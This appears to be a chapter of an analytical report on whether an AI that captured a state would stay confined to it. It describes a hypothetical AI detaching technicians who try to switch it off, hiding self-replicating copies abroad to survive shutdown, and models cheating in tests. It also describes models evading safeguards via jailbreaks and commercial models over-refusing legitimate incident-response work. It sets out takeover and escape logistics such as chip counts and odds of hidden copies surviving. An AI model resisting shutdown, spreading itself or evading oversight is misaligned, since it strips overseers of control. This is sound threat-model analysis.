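Sanctions and closed borders have not kept North Korea, a poor country, out of foreign networks, partly because its isolation is incomplete. It connects to the internet through China and Russia, and many of its hackers and money launderers work abroad. An AI in charge of a country like that would inherit these arrangements, and stolen money could pay for things it could not make at home, such as rented compute. The AI would not inherit control of any foreign state, since years of very successful theft have not given North Korea such control.

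### Hacking without the hackers

All three campaigns needed skilled people, who are in limited supply even in large states. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI was beginning to ease this shortage. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about thirty targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases, and Claude sometimes produced false findings, such as passwords that did not work or supposed secrets that were already public.

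The agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later had no human operators. Agents like these would mainly increase the number of operations a captured state could run, rather than the kinds. A government that once had enough experts for twenty serious operations at a time could run as many as its compute allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), official guidance for large organisations, warns that attackers with AI may find a flaw, work out how to use it within hours, and attack many victims at once.

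An AI attacking a hundred countries at once would also make more mistakes that people could notice, and a hundred governments would have a reason to share what they found. If neighbouring countries were still deciding whether the president was really in charge, the AI might do better with a quiet operation against three of them.

### What defenders can do with the same tools

AI that can find a flaw in a program can also help its owners fix it. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were repaired. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell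 postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

The defenders seem to have won that race, though they imposed some disruption on themselves. They had a head start because the people who found the flaws told the maintainers. An AI that ruled a state could have found the same flaws and kept them secret.

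How much patching helps then depends on how many of the AI's secret flaws the defenders also find. Suppose it knows of 20 in some widely used program, and defenders find and fix 90% of all the flaws there, with each as likely to be caught as any other. The chance that they have caught all of the AI's is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. On average two of the 20 would survive, and one may be enough. The true odds could be better, because AI systems that search in similar ways will tend to find the same flaws. But catching most flaws is clearly a good deal less reassuring than it sounds.

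A mathematical proof can do better because it rules out a whole class of flaws at once. The day after the PHP fixes, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. It had to fix bugs in some of them first. This work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the small core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

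Each proof covers only the property and conditions it states. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. None would stop an attacker who has a stolen password, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started with working passwords and keys that someone had left exposed on the internet. Proofs will probably make the best-maintained software much harder to break, and attackers will then probably look for careless people and old machines.

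Old machines are a large part of the problem, since governments and power companies keep equipment for decades. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC, advises organisations to replace or isolate such systems "where operationally possible", and PM&C recommends connecting fewer government systems to the internet. The standard objection is that the Stuxnet worm got into the plant at Natanz, probably on a portable drive, even though the plant had no internet connection.

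Disconnecting a network from the internet protects it better against lasting control than against disruption. Once inside Natanz, Stuxnet could only follow the instructions it came with, since nobody outside could send it new ones. An AI that got a program into an isolated power station might wreck the turbines, but it could hardly run the station from another country unless a working copy of the AI had got in too. Disconnection also helped Maersk recover from NotPetya. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the company recovered one essential set of records from its office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computer offline before NotPetya could reach it.

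### Throwing intruders out

Defenders do not have to keep every intruder out if they can find and remove the ones that get in. Suppose an AI has a chance b each week of breaking into any network it does not already hold, and that owners take T weeks on average to expel it. In the long run it will hold about

bT / (1 + bT)

of the networks at any one time. With a 2% chance per week and four weeks to expel it, the share is about 7%. If the AI becomes five times better at breaking in, the share rises to 29%. If the owners then learn to expel it in one week, it falls back to 9%. The figures are invented, but they show why an improvement in attack need not lead to lasting control if defence speeds up as well.

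Hugging Face's experience gives some grounds for hope that AI can help defenders. An AI system that sorted its security alerts helped it spot the break-in, and AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where people would have needed days. But the commercial AI models it tried first unexpectedly refused to process the attack data, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

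The Medicare breach is much less encouraging. The agent left on its own, but if it had stayed, nobody would have looked for it for at least 83 days, or about twelve weeks. At a 2% chance of entry per week, a twelve-week stay would give an AI about 19% of networks. An AI that tried to hide could presumably last longer than one that was just passing through.

The formula also overstates the defenders' chances, because it treats break-ins as separate events. One break-in often yields the passwords for the next, and countries share so much software that a single flaw can expose thousands of networks to attack in the same hour. The formula also measures only how much the AI holds, which matters little if the aim is disruption. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so a defender who took a week to expel intruders would have been too late to prevent it.

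### From a foreign network to a foreign country

Even an intruder that stays for months has less power than the president's system has at home, where police detained the technicians who tried to switch it off. If the same system broke into a neighbouring country's electricity grid, the engineers there could still walk into the control room, disconnect the computers, work the switches by hand and reinstall everything from clean copies. This might take weeks, and patients might die in hospitals without power. But the engineers would still be in charge afterwards, because the AI has no police in that country to keep them out.

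An AI takeover would almost certainly not stay strictly within one country's computer networks, since an AI agent working on a research question has already put a file on a foreign government's server.

There is a real risk that a takeover would not stay inside one country in the middle sense, which rules out decisive control abroad. A hidden foothold in a neighbour's grid would give the AI decisive control if it could cut the power whenever it chose. A capable AI with a state's resources could probably do this to at least some of its neighbours, since human hackers have already done comparable damage with far fewer resources. The neighbours' best protection would be to disconnect what they could and find the footholds early, but the Australian case suggests that governments are not yet good at finding them.

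Loose confinement looks safer, because a government that can rebuild its networks and run its power stations by hand can refuse the AI's demands, even if refusing is very expensive. This is least certain for a small country with few engineers that does nearly everything online. If the attacks never stopped and each rebuilt network lasted only a month, its government might decide it could not keep refusing.

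It also assumes that people abroad still do the essential work. Suppose the neighbour, like the president, has handed its police dispatch and drones to software. An intruder that took over this software could lock the engineers out of the control room, and would then have the same control there that the president's system had at home.

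## Could working copies of the AI run abroad?

If the neighbour had bought its police dispatch software from the company that supplied the president's system, the same model would be working in both countries. It would not have to break into the neighbour's dispatch system, because officials there would have given it the passwords.

A working copy of the AI needs the model weights, enough chips to run them, and a connection to something it can read or act on. Copies could be abroad before the takeover because the developer sells, hosts or publishes the model there. After the takeover, people or the AI could move copies abroad by buying hardware, stealing weights or renting machines. The AI could also spread from machine to machine by itself. Most of the recent experiments are about an AI that spreads itself, but copies already abroad are probably a bigger threat to confinement.

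### The same model in twelve countries

How a developer supplies a model determines who can stop it. If the developer hosts the model, the weights stay on its machines and customers abroad send requests over the internet, so the company or its government can end the service at short notice. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A police force that won't send its records abroad might pay to have a copy on its own machines, and that copy could keep running after the developer went bankrupt.

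Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone may already have downloaded it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who identify diseased cassava plants using a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. A model trained domestically may also spread abroad. A public consortium trained Switzerland's national model on public supercomputers, then released its weights, data and code to everyone. If the AI that captures a state is an open-weight model, strict confinement has failed before the takeover begins.

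Suppose the company that sold the president his system also sold the same model to police forces in eleven other countries. If the model learned in training to serve the police record instead of the public, every copy would have this flaw, because the training took place before the company shipped any of them. The system in a second country might refuse to release a prisoner in the same month as the president's system, without any contact between the two. Confinement would then have failed even though nothing had spread from the captured state.

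Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that his computer's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. Intel had left some entries out of a table built into the chip, so other Pentiums with the same design made the same mistakes wherever in the world they were, and isolating Nicely's computer would not have prevented them.

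Some invented numbers show how much a shared flaw could matter. Give the model a 10% chance of having a flaw that can lead to a takeover. If it has the flaw, give each country that uses it a 30% chance of being captured, and if it doesn't, no chance at all. Each country then starts with a 3% risk. But once the president's country has been captured, the flaw is certain, and the chance that the other eleven all escape is

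0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. If each country had faced its own separate 3% risk, the chance would have been 0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.72. A takeover in one country would therefore be very bad news for every other country using the same model.

Nobody has found a flaw that serious in a model. The closest evidence concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards against misuse between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the protected models of Anthropic, which employs Fasano and colleagues and competes with Z.ai. Everyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the same weak safeguards.

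Weak safeguards help people misuse a model, which is a different problem from a model having aims of its own. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model cheated and violated instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, which is closer to misalignment. This is much less serious than detaining technicians, but every copy of the model would share the tendency.

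### Same weights, different behaviour

Weights are only part of an AI system. The same model can behave quite differently with different instructions or permissions, or when people check its work.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reports how often an open-weight model refused to break into test machines. The model refused in 62% of attempts at the first of three stages, in none at the second and in 78% at the third. The researchers found that the refusals were inconsistent and that rewording the task could remove them.

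False information can also change what a model does. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, they were online, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. They also lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. This supports the reply, since the models might have held back without the false information. But it also suggests that a model that is harmless in one country could easily do damage in another where someone has set it up badly.

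Permissions probably matter even more than instructions. In one of the eleven countries, the model may only suggest where to send patrols, while a human dispatcher decides. It could have the same flaw as the president's system and still have no drones to command and no way to lock anyone out of a building. If such limits cut the risk to 2% in each country, the chance that all eleven escape rises to 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80, even if the model is certain to have the flaw.

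The reply could therefore still support the claim that the takeover would stay inside one country, provided that most customers are more careful than the president was. Some surely would be, since he bought the software because he had just survived a coup attempt and wanted to depend on fewer people, and few other customers would share that motive. But the company would presumably sell everyone much the same product with similar default settings, and three years of low recorded unrest would make it look effective. A police chief abroad who asked how the president had achieved this would learn that he had stopped requiring officers to approve each decision.

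A takeover in one country could also warn the others, as Nicely's discovery warned owners of other Pentiums. Governments that heard about it in time could take the model off police dispatch before anything went wrong. But if the president still appeared on television every evening, the takeover might stay hidden from them for months. And if the flaw has serious effects only once the model controls enough of the state, countries that installed it in the same year could reach that point at about the same time, leaving them less time to act than they expected.

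The twelve copies might not act together. Each would look after its own country's records, and two neighbouring copies might even work against each other, for example by each pushing protesters across the border. But they could still find each other useful, as OpenAI's agents did when they divided up the attack on Hugging Face. If the copies never cooperated, there would still be several captured states, each with its own AI, and fewer free countries left to respond.

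### Easy to move, expensive to run

Suppose instead that the president's system is unique, and that no copy exists abroad when it takes over. Moving one would be easy. Take a model with one trillion parameters, which are the learned numbers that make up its weights, stored at one byte each. The file is a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so over a line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second the transfer takes

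(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. The file would also fit on a portable drive in a diplomat's pocket. This is a realistic size for a current model, since Amazon's open-weight Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters.

Running the model is much harder. The chips have to hold all of the weights in memory at once, and many AI chips have 80 gigabytes each. The minimum is therefore

10¹² ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 12.5

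or 13 chips, before counting the memory the model needs for whatever it is working on. Such chips usually come in machines of eight, so in practice the AI would want two machines. Storing the numbers less precisely could halve the requirement, at some cost in quality, and newer chips have more memory. But larger models need more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, writes that some of the most advanced models are thought to have upwards of five trillion parameters. At one byte each, a model that size would take 11 hours to send and 63 chips to hold.

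Air and colleagues put the rent for two 80-gigabyte chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, running one copy on 13 chips for a year would cost roughly $285,000 to $455,000, which is a tiny sum for a state. The $2 billion that North Korean hackers stole in 2025 would cover roughly 4,000 to 7,000 copies for a year. Each copy can work on many requests at once, so the number of tasks under way could be far larger than the number of copies.

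Getting enough chips would therefore be harder than paying for them. Several thousand copies would need more than 50,000 chips, and few companies have that many to spare. A company that did would probably ask who the customer was, and other firms would be bidding for the same chips. A few dozen copies, spread among rental companies under different names, seem much more achievable. They need not look suspicious, because ordinary AI firms also load large models onto rented chips. But the rental companies could switch the copies off as soon as they found out what they were, and the AI would have no police abroad to prevent this.

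People abroad might also bring in copies on purpose. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights to study how the AI governs, or a neighbouring ruler could ask to buy the system. A stolen copy on a sealed test machine gives the AI no power, but the AI could gain a great deal if the neighbouring ruler put a copy in charge of his police.

The AI could also operate abroad without its own weights. A set of instructions and a record of past work, both tiny files, can make a rented commercial model pursue at least roughly the same goals. This stand-in would need no chips of its own, but the company hosting the model could shut it down by closing the account. It would also have to get past the company's safeguards, and it might be much less capable than the original.

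### Copies that spread themselves

An AI could avoid renting computers by taking over other people's and running copies of itself on them. Researchers have tested whether AI models can do this, and their results have changed quickly.

The usual baseline is RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025. Its 86 tasks cover the separate skills needed for self-replication, from obtaining resources to staying on a machine for a long time, but no model had to carry out the whole process. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The researchers concluded that current models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving rapidly.

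A year later, Air and colleagues tested the whole process. In May 2026 they reported that Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, had copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland, then to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the initial instructions. The last copy could have continued, but the researchers stopped the experiment there.

The test conditions made this much easier than it would be outside the laboratory. The researchers had told the model to copy itself, and they had set up the machines for it to attack. Each machine had a suitable chip, a single easy weakness and none of the defences that a real company would normally add. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would be finding machines that are powerful enough to run the model, reachable over the internet and easy to break into, but they did not test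 this.

The model also failed often. Against the first target, it produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. A larger model in the same family succeeded in 19%, and in later stages, against different targets, in 9% and then 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it had no access to its own weights, so the researchers had it install Qwen's instead. Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, reached 6% on the same test. Another study, of AI worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), found an overall success rate of about 37% for a full attack, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

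Copies can spread even at a low success rate, because a copy that fails can try again elsewhere. The number of copies grows if each one produces more than one successor, on average, before someone removes it. At a success rate of 6%, each copy would need to make about 17 attempts. Air and colleagues found that each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. That would leave time for at least 240 attempts, so the spread would depend less on time than on whether each copy could find 17 suitable machines to try. Today only a small share of the servers on the internet has the right chips, though the share is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

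### The television boxes

Household devices could remove the shortage of targets, because they are numerous and often poorly secured. Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue in an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models may be able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes within months.

One test examined whether a useful model could run on television boxes that cost about $55 each. A 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 ran across 15 of them, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so this is about 18 words a minute, slower than most people type. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

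A third test measured spread across eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, reached all eight in four out of five trials. It was the only open-weight model that completed every step, but it is far too large to run on a television box. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Based on how fast small models have improved, Zhou and Freeman estimate that these models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

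The study quickly drew objections. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices asked for no password. He argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline suggested. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists a further objection, that the model controlling the spread ran somewhere else. This seems the most serious objection, because a program that spreads to ovens so that it cannot be shut down in one place would still stop if someone shut down the data centre directing it.

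Zhou and Freeman accept part of this, describing the results with unprotected devices as an upper bound and writing that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their forecast also assumes that small models will keep improving at the same rate, and that a model that matches GLM-5.2 in a simplified test can do the job on real devices. The first assumption looks reasonable given the past two years, but the second is much less certain.

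They expect any such spread to be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. But if the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices to infect. Defenders would still have more time to react than they had with NotPetya. Removing the infection from devices in a million homes would be harder, since the owners would have little reason to notice it.

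A million boxes would provide little computing power. At 15 boxes per copy, they could run about 67,000 copies of the small model, together producing about 26,000 tokens a second. A few well-equipped data-centre machines could probably match that.

Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether an AI would try to spread without instructions. In some experiments, models did try under particular pressures, such as a threat of replacement. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary AI agents today, but less so about an AI that has already seized a state, because that AI has shown it will resist being switched off, and a copy abroad would help it do so.

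### What could the copies do?

How much copies abroad could achieve depends partly on how good they are compared with defenders' AI systems. Open-weight models give a rough idea of this gap, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them with the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that the companies behind the closed models may have reached those levels earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

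The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that GLM-5.2 was still well below the strongest closed American models at hacking.

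Hacking ability can improve a lot in six months. Two closed models released in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps that AISI had ever seen. If the copies abroad were no better than open-weight models, defenders with the newest closed models would usually have the better AI. A model small enough to fit on a television box would be much further behind. But even a lagging model can harm people who are slow to update their software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

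The lag would also matter much less if the captured state's AI were one of the most advanced models, because its copies would be as good as anything the defenders had. But each copy might need 63 chips instead of one, which would make it easier to find. With limited compute abroad, the AI could run either many weak copies or a few strong ones.

Defenders can use the same published models. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 when it was attacked, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a criminal gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The critic is probably right about countries with few engineers.

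In 2024, METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, described a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents get money and compute, use them to run more copies, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. Copies spread over many hidden sites would have no central machine to unplug, and all of them would have the same reason to keep the whole population running.

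Even a large number of copies would not necessarily have much power. A thousand hidden copies could commit a lot of fraud and still be unable to force a foreign minister to resign. The copies would have to buy or steal compute while governments and chip makers tried to keep it from them. Governments would have an advantage because a handful of companies make new chips and most of those chips go to a few countries (72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues). As better chips replaced old ones, copies stuck on stolen or ageing hardware would fall further behind. They would also have no soldiers, no courts and no legal right to anything they held.

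This objection is persuasive for rogue agents acting alone, which is the case METR had in mind. It is weaker when a state supports the copies. The captured state could pay their bills, hide them behind its companies and embassies, and send them improved weights every few months. In return, the copies could continue the state's operations if other countries cut its cables. A copy inside an isolated power station could also give orders there without a connection to the outside, which Stuxnet could not do at Natanz. Such a copy need not be large, since Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip.

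Hidden copies abroad would also help the AI survive if foreign governments bombed the president's data centre. If there were 30 copies and investigators had a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, assuming that finding one did not help them find the rest. The AI would probably survive the bombing, but it would lose the police and the drones, and the thirty million people might get their country back. Being likely to survive could give the AI less reason to strike first. Foreign governments would also have less reason to attack, since they could no longer expect one raid to end the problem.

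All of this is compatible with the middle sense of confinement, which allows copies abroad as long as they control nothing decisive. A copy hidden on a rented server would break that condition only if it gained control of something like a police force or a power grid. In the eleven countries that bought the president's system, the copies may already have that kind of control. Those governments could protect themselves by switching the model off if they still had people who knew how to dispatch the police without it.

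## How far do other countries depend on its software, cloud and AI services?

Suppose the company that sold the same police model to twelve countries is based in the president's capital. Every month it sends its customers a new version, which their computers install overnight. Once the president's AI system controls the company, it can write the next version itself. It can also withhold updates, leaving eleven foreign police forces to manage without them.

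A state whose companies supply other countries has two kinds of power over them. One is a supply cut-off, which means withholding a product, service, spare part or update to put pressure on a customer country. The other is supplier access, a company's continuing technical ability to change, read or disable what it has sold. A customer notices a cut-off at once, as the supplier usually intends, but supplier access can go unused for years and then be used in secret.

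An AI that captured a state would get both levers along with the country's companies. Foreign customers have already given these companies access to their systems, so the AI would only have to make the companies obey, and governments already have legal powers for that. China's intelligence law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a warrant demand data that American providers control, even if it is stored abroad. In a free country the managers could go to court, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI that controlled the police and the courts could stop most of this. If software agents already wrote and released the company's code, the AI might not need the managers.

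### What an update can do

A software maker turns its new code into a finished program and signs it digitally with a key that nobody else should have. Customers' machines regularly check the maker's servers for new versions. When they find one, they verify its signature, which proves that it came from the maker but not that it is harmless. They then install it, often with enough privileges to alter any file on the machine.

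Russia's foreign intelligence service exploited this in 2020 through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program helps large organisations manage their networks. The Russians had broken into the system that built Orion, and they swapped in a file of their own while it was building new versions. SolarWinds then digitally signed the altered versions, and up to 18,000 customers installed them, starting that March. The hidden code waited for up to two weeks before contacting the Russians, who went on to break into about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies, well under 1% of the organisations they could have entered. They were probably holding back to avoid notice, and they went undetected until December, when the security company FireEye looked into an unfamiliar phone that someone had registered to an employee's account.

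The hard part of that operation was breaking into SolarWinds. An AI that ruled the country where such a company builds its software could skip that step.

The accidental CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows how fast a software update can spread worldwide. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty configuration file for its intrusion-protection program, which runs in the most privileged part of Windows. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total, but a disproportionate number belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Many could not start up to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. China was almost unaffected because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

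CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers recover. A hostile supplier could have erased their disks, chosen which countries to hit, or set every machine to fail on the same date months later. The delay would defeat the usual precaution of trying an update on a few machines first.

Customers such as ministries could stop installing updates from a supplier they no longer trusted, but their software would then keep its known flaws, leaving them exposed to other attackers. They would also still be at risk from the supplier, which has the program's source code and is well placed to find the flaws.

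### Data centres on foreign soil

Three American companies dominate the cloud business, which rents out computers, storage and software over a network. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts Amazon's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure that quarter at 28%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 15%, a total of 63%. Those figures include American customers, so Europe is a better test of foreign dependence. The three companies had 70% of the European market in July 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their share fell from 29% to 15% because the market grew sixfold. The American companies were still far ahead in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026).

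These shares measure spending, so a euro spent on storing holiday photographs counts as much as a euro spent on storing hospital records. A country could spend little on foreign cloud services and still run its payment system on them.

Many of the servers that foreign customers use are in the customers' own countries. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, assuring British MPs that the company's infrastructure in the UK is "not on wheels". But a cloud company runs its data centres through software that controls who may log in, which machines start and where the data goes, and its engineers can often change that software from another continent. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted British banks and the tax authority's website. A deliberate order from headquarters could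 presumably do more, such as locking customers out or copying or deleting their files. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent.

Customers can protect themselves in several ways, but few of these stop a provider both from reading their data and from cutting off access to it. A customer can encrypt files with a key kept on its own premises. The provider then can't read the stored files, but it can still delete them or refuse to give them back. Files are also less protected while in use, because an ordinary program has to decrypt them on the provider's machine first. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory while the program runs, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which may be based in the same country as the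 cloud company.

A local company can also operate the foreign software. The French company Thales does this with Google through a joint venture called S3NS, which holds a French government certificate for handling sensitive data. Because local staff control the building and the logins, a sudden cut-off is much harder. But S3NS still needs updates from Google, so it remains dependent, though a cut-off would take longer to have an effect. Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises without a connection, though Milward told the MPs that it does so "over a period of time for certain types of workload". Microsoft has also offered to keep a copy of its source code in a Swiss vault, according to NL Times. That might help Europeans repair the software if Microsoft disappeared, but they would still need engineers who understood it.

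A European provider gives the best protection because no foreign cloud company is involved, though its servers still depend on foreign chipmakers. Governments have begun to buy on this basis. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded "sovereign cloud" contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups led by European companies, one of which includes S3NS (IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report). The Dutch government signed an agreement with one of the four lead companies in the same month. The Commission's contracts are still small, averaging at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of a European cloud market that Synergy Research Group put at €61 billion in 2024.

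### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. The Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His British bank had also blocked his accounts.

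Microsoft disputes part of this. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, and had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It did not say who disconnected him. Milward told the MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision, but Microsoft later corrected that claim.

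Whoever disconnected the account, an official of an international court in the Netherlands lost his email because of an order from a foreign government with power over the court's supplier. Only one mailbox was affected, and he found a replacement. The court has since decided to move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German open-source package.

A company can also cut off a foreign customer without any order from its government. In September 2025 Microsoft's president told employees that it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*), after the Guardian had published allegations about how an Israeli military unit was using them. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved its stored data elsewhere. It had plenty of engineers and several weeks' notice, but a small country's health service would probably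 have neither.

### AI that runs abroad

AI services are easier to cut off than most software, because the customer usually has no copy of the model. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). By that night it had asked Amazon, which resells the models, to withdraw them for "all users in all regions" (LBC).

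More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos. Worldwide access to Fable returned around 1 July, after less than three weeks (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's older models had worked throughout, so most customers could use those instead. Switching to another American company would have helped less than it seemed, because in the same month a second American developer released its newest models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

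A British parliamentary committee took the episode as a warning. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said that without a realistic plan the UK risked losing access "at the whim of its partners" (Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*).

A provider's access to the model it hosts may matter more than the cut-off that worried Onwurah. Customers send their questions to the provider's machines, where the provider can read them. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, so whoever controlled Anthropic would get a month of those customers' work. The provider can also change the model between one question and the next, and the customer has no copy to check for changes. A foreign ministry that uses such a model to summarise cables, or an army that uses it to plan deliveries, would be trusting the provider both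 to keep its secrets and to answer honestly. A single customer can spread this dependence to many countries and organisations. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries, and building products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies.

Personal agents extend a supplier's access to what people own. An agent that pays bills and books travel has standing permission to act in its user's email and bank accounts, and the company running the model could misuse that permission. If two million people in a neighbouring country had such agents, and each agent moved €500 abroad on the same morning, a billion euros would leave the country's banks. The banks could cancel the agents' permissions, probably within hours, and try to reverse the payments. Misuse on a smaller scale, such as one diplomat's agent forwarding her calendar,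 would be much less likely to be noticed.

Governments of supplier countries want to increase this dependence. President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of complete AI packages, and the programme opened that October. The packages include chips, servers, data systems, models, security software and cloud services (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026)). Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* gives one aim of the programme as making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A country that bought a whole package would depend less on China and more on the United States, and it would have trouble replacing the parts one at a time.

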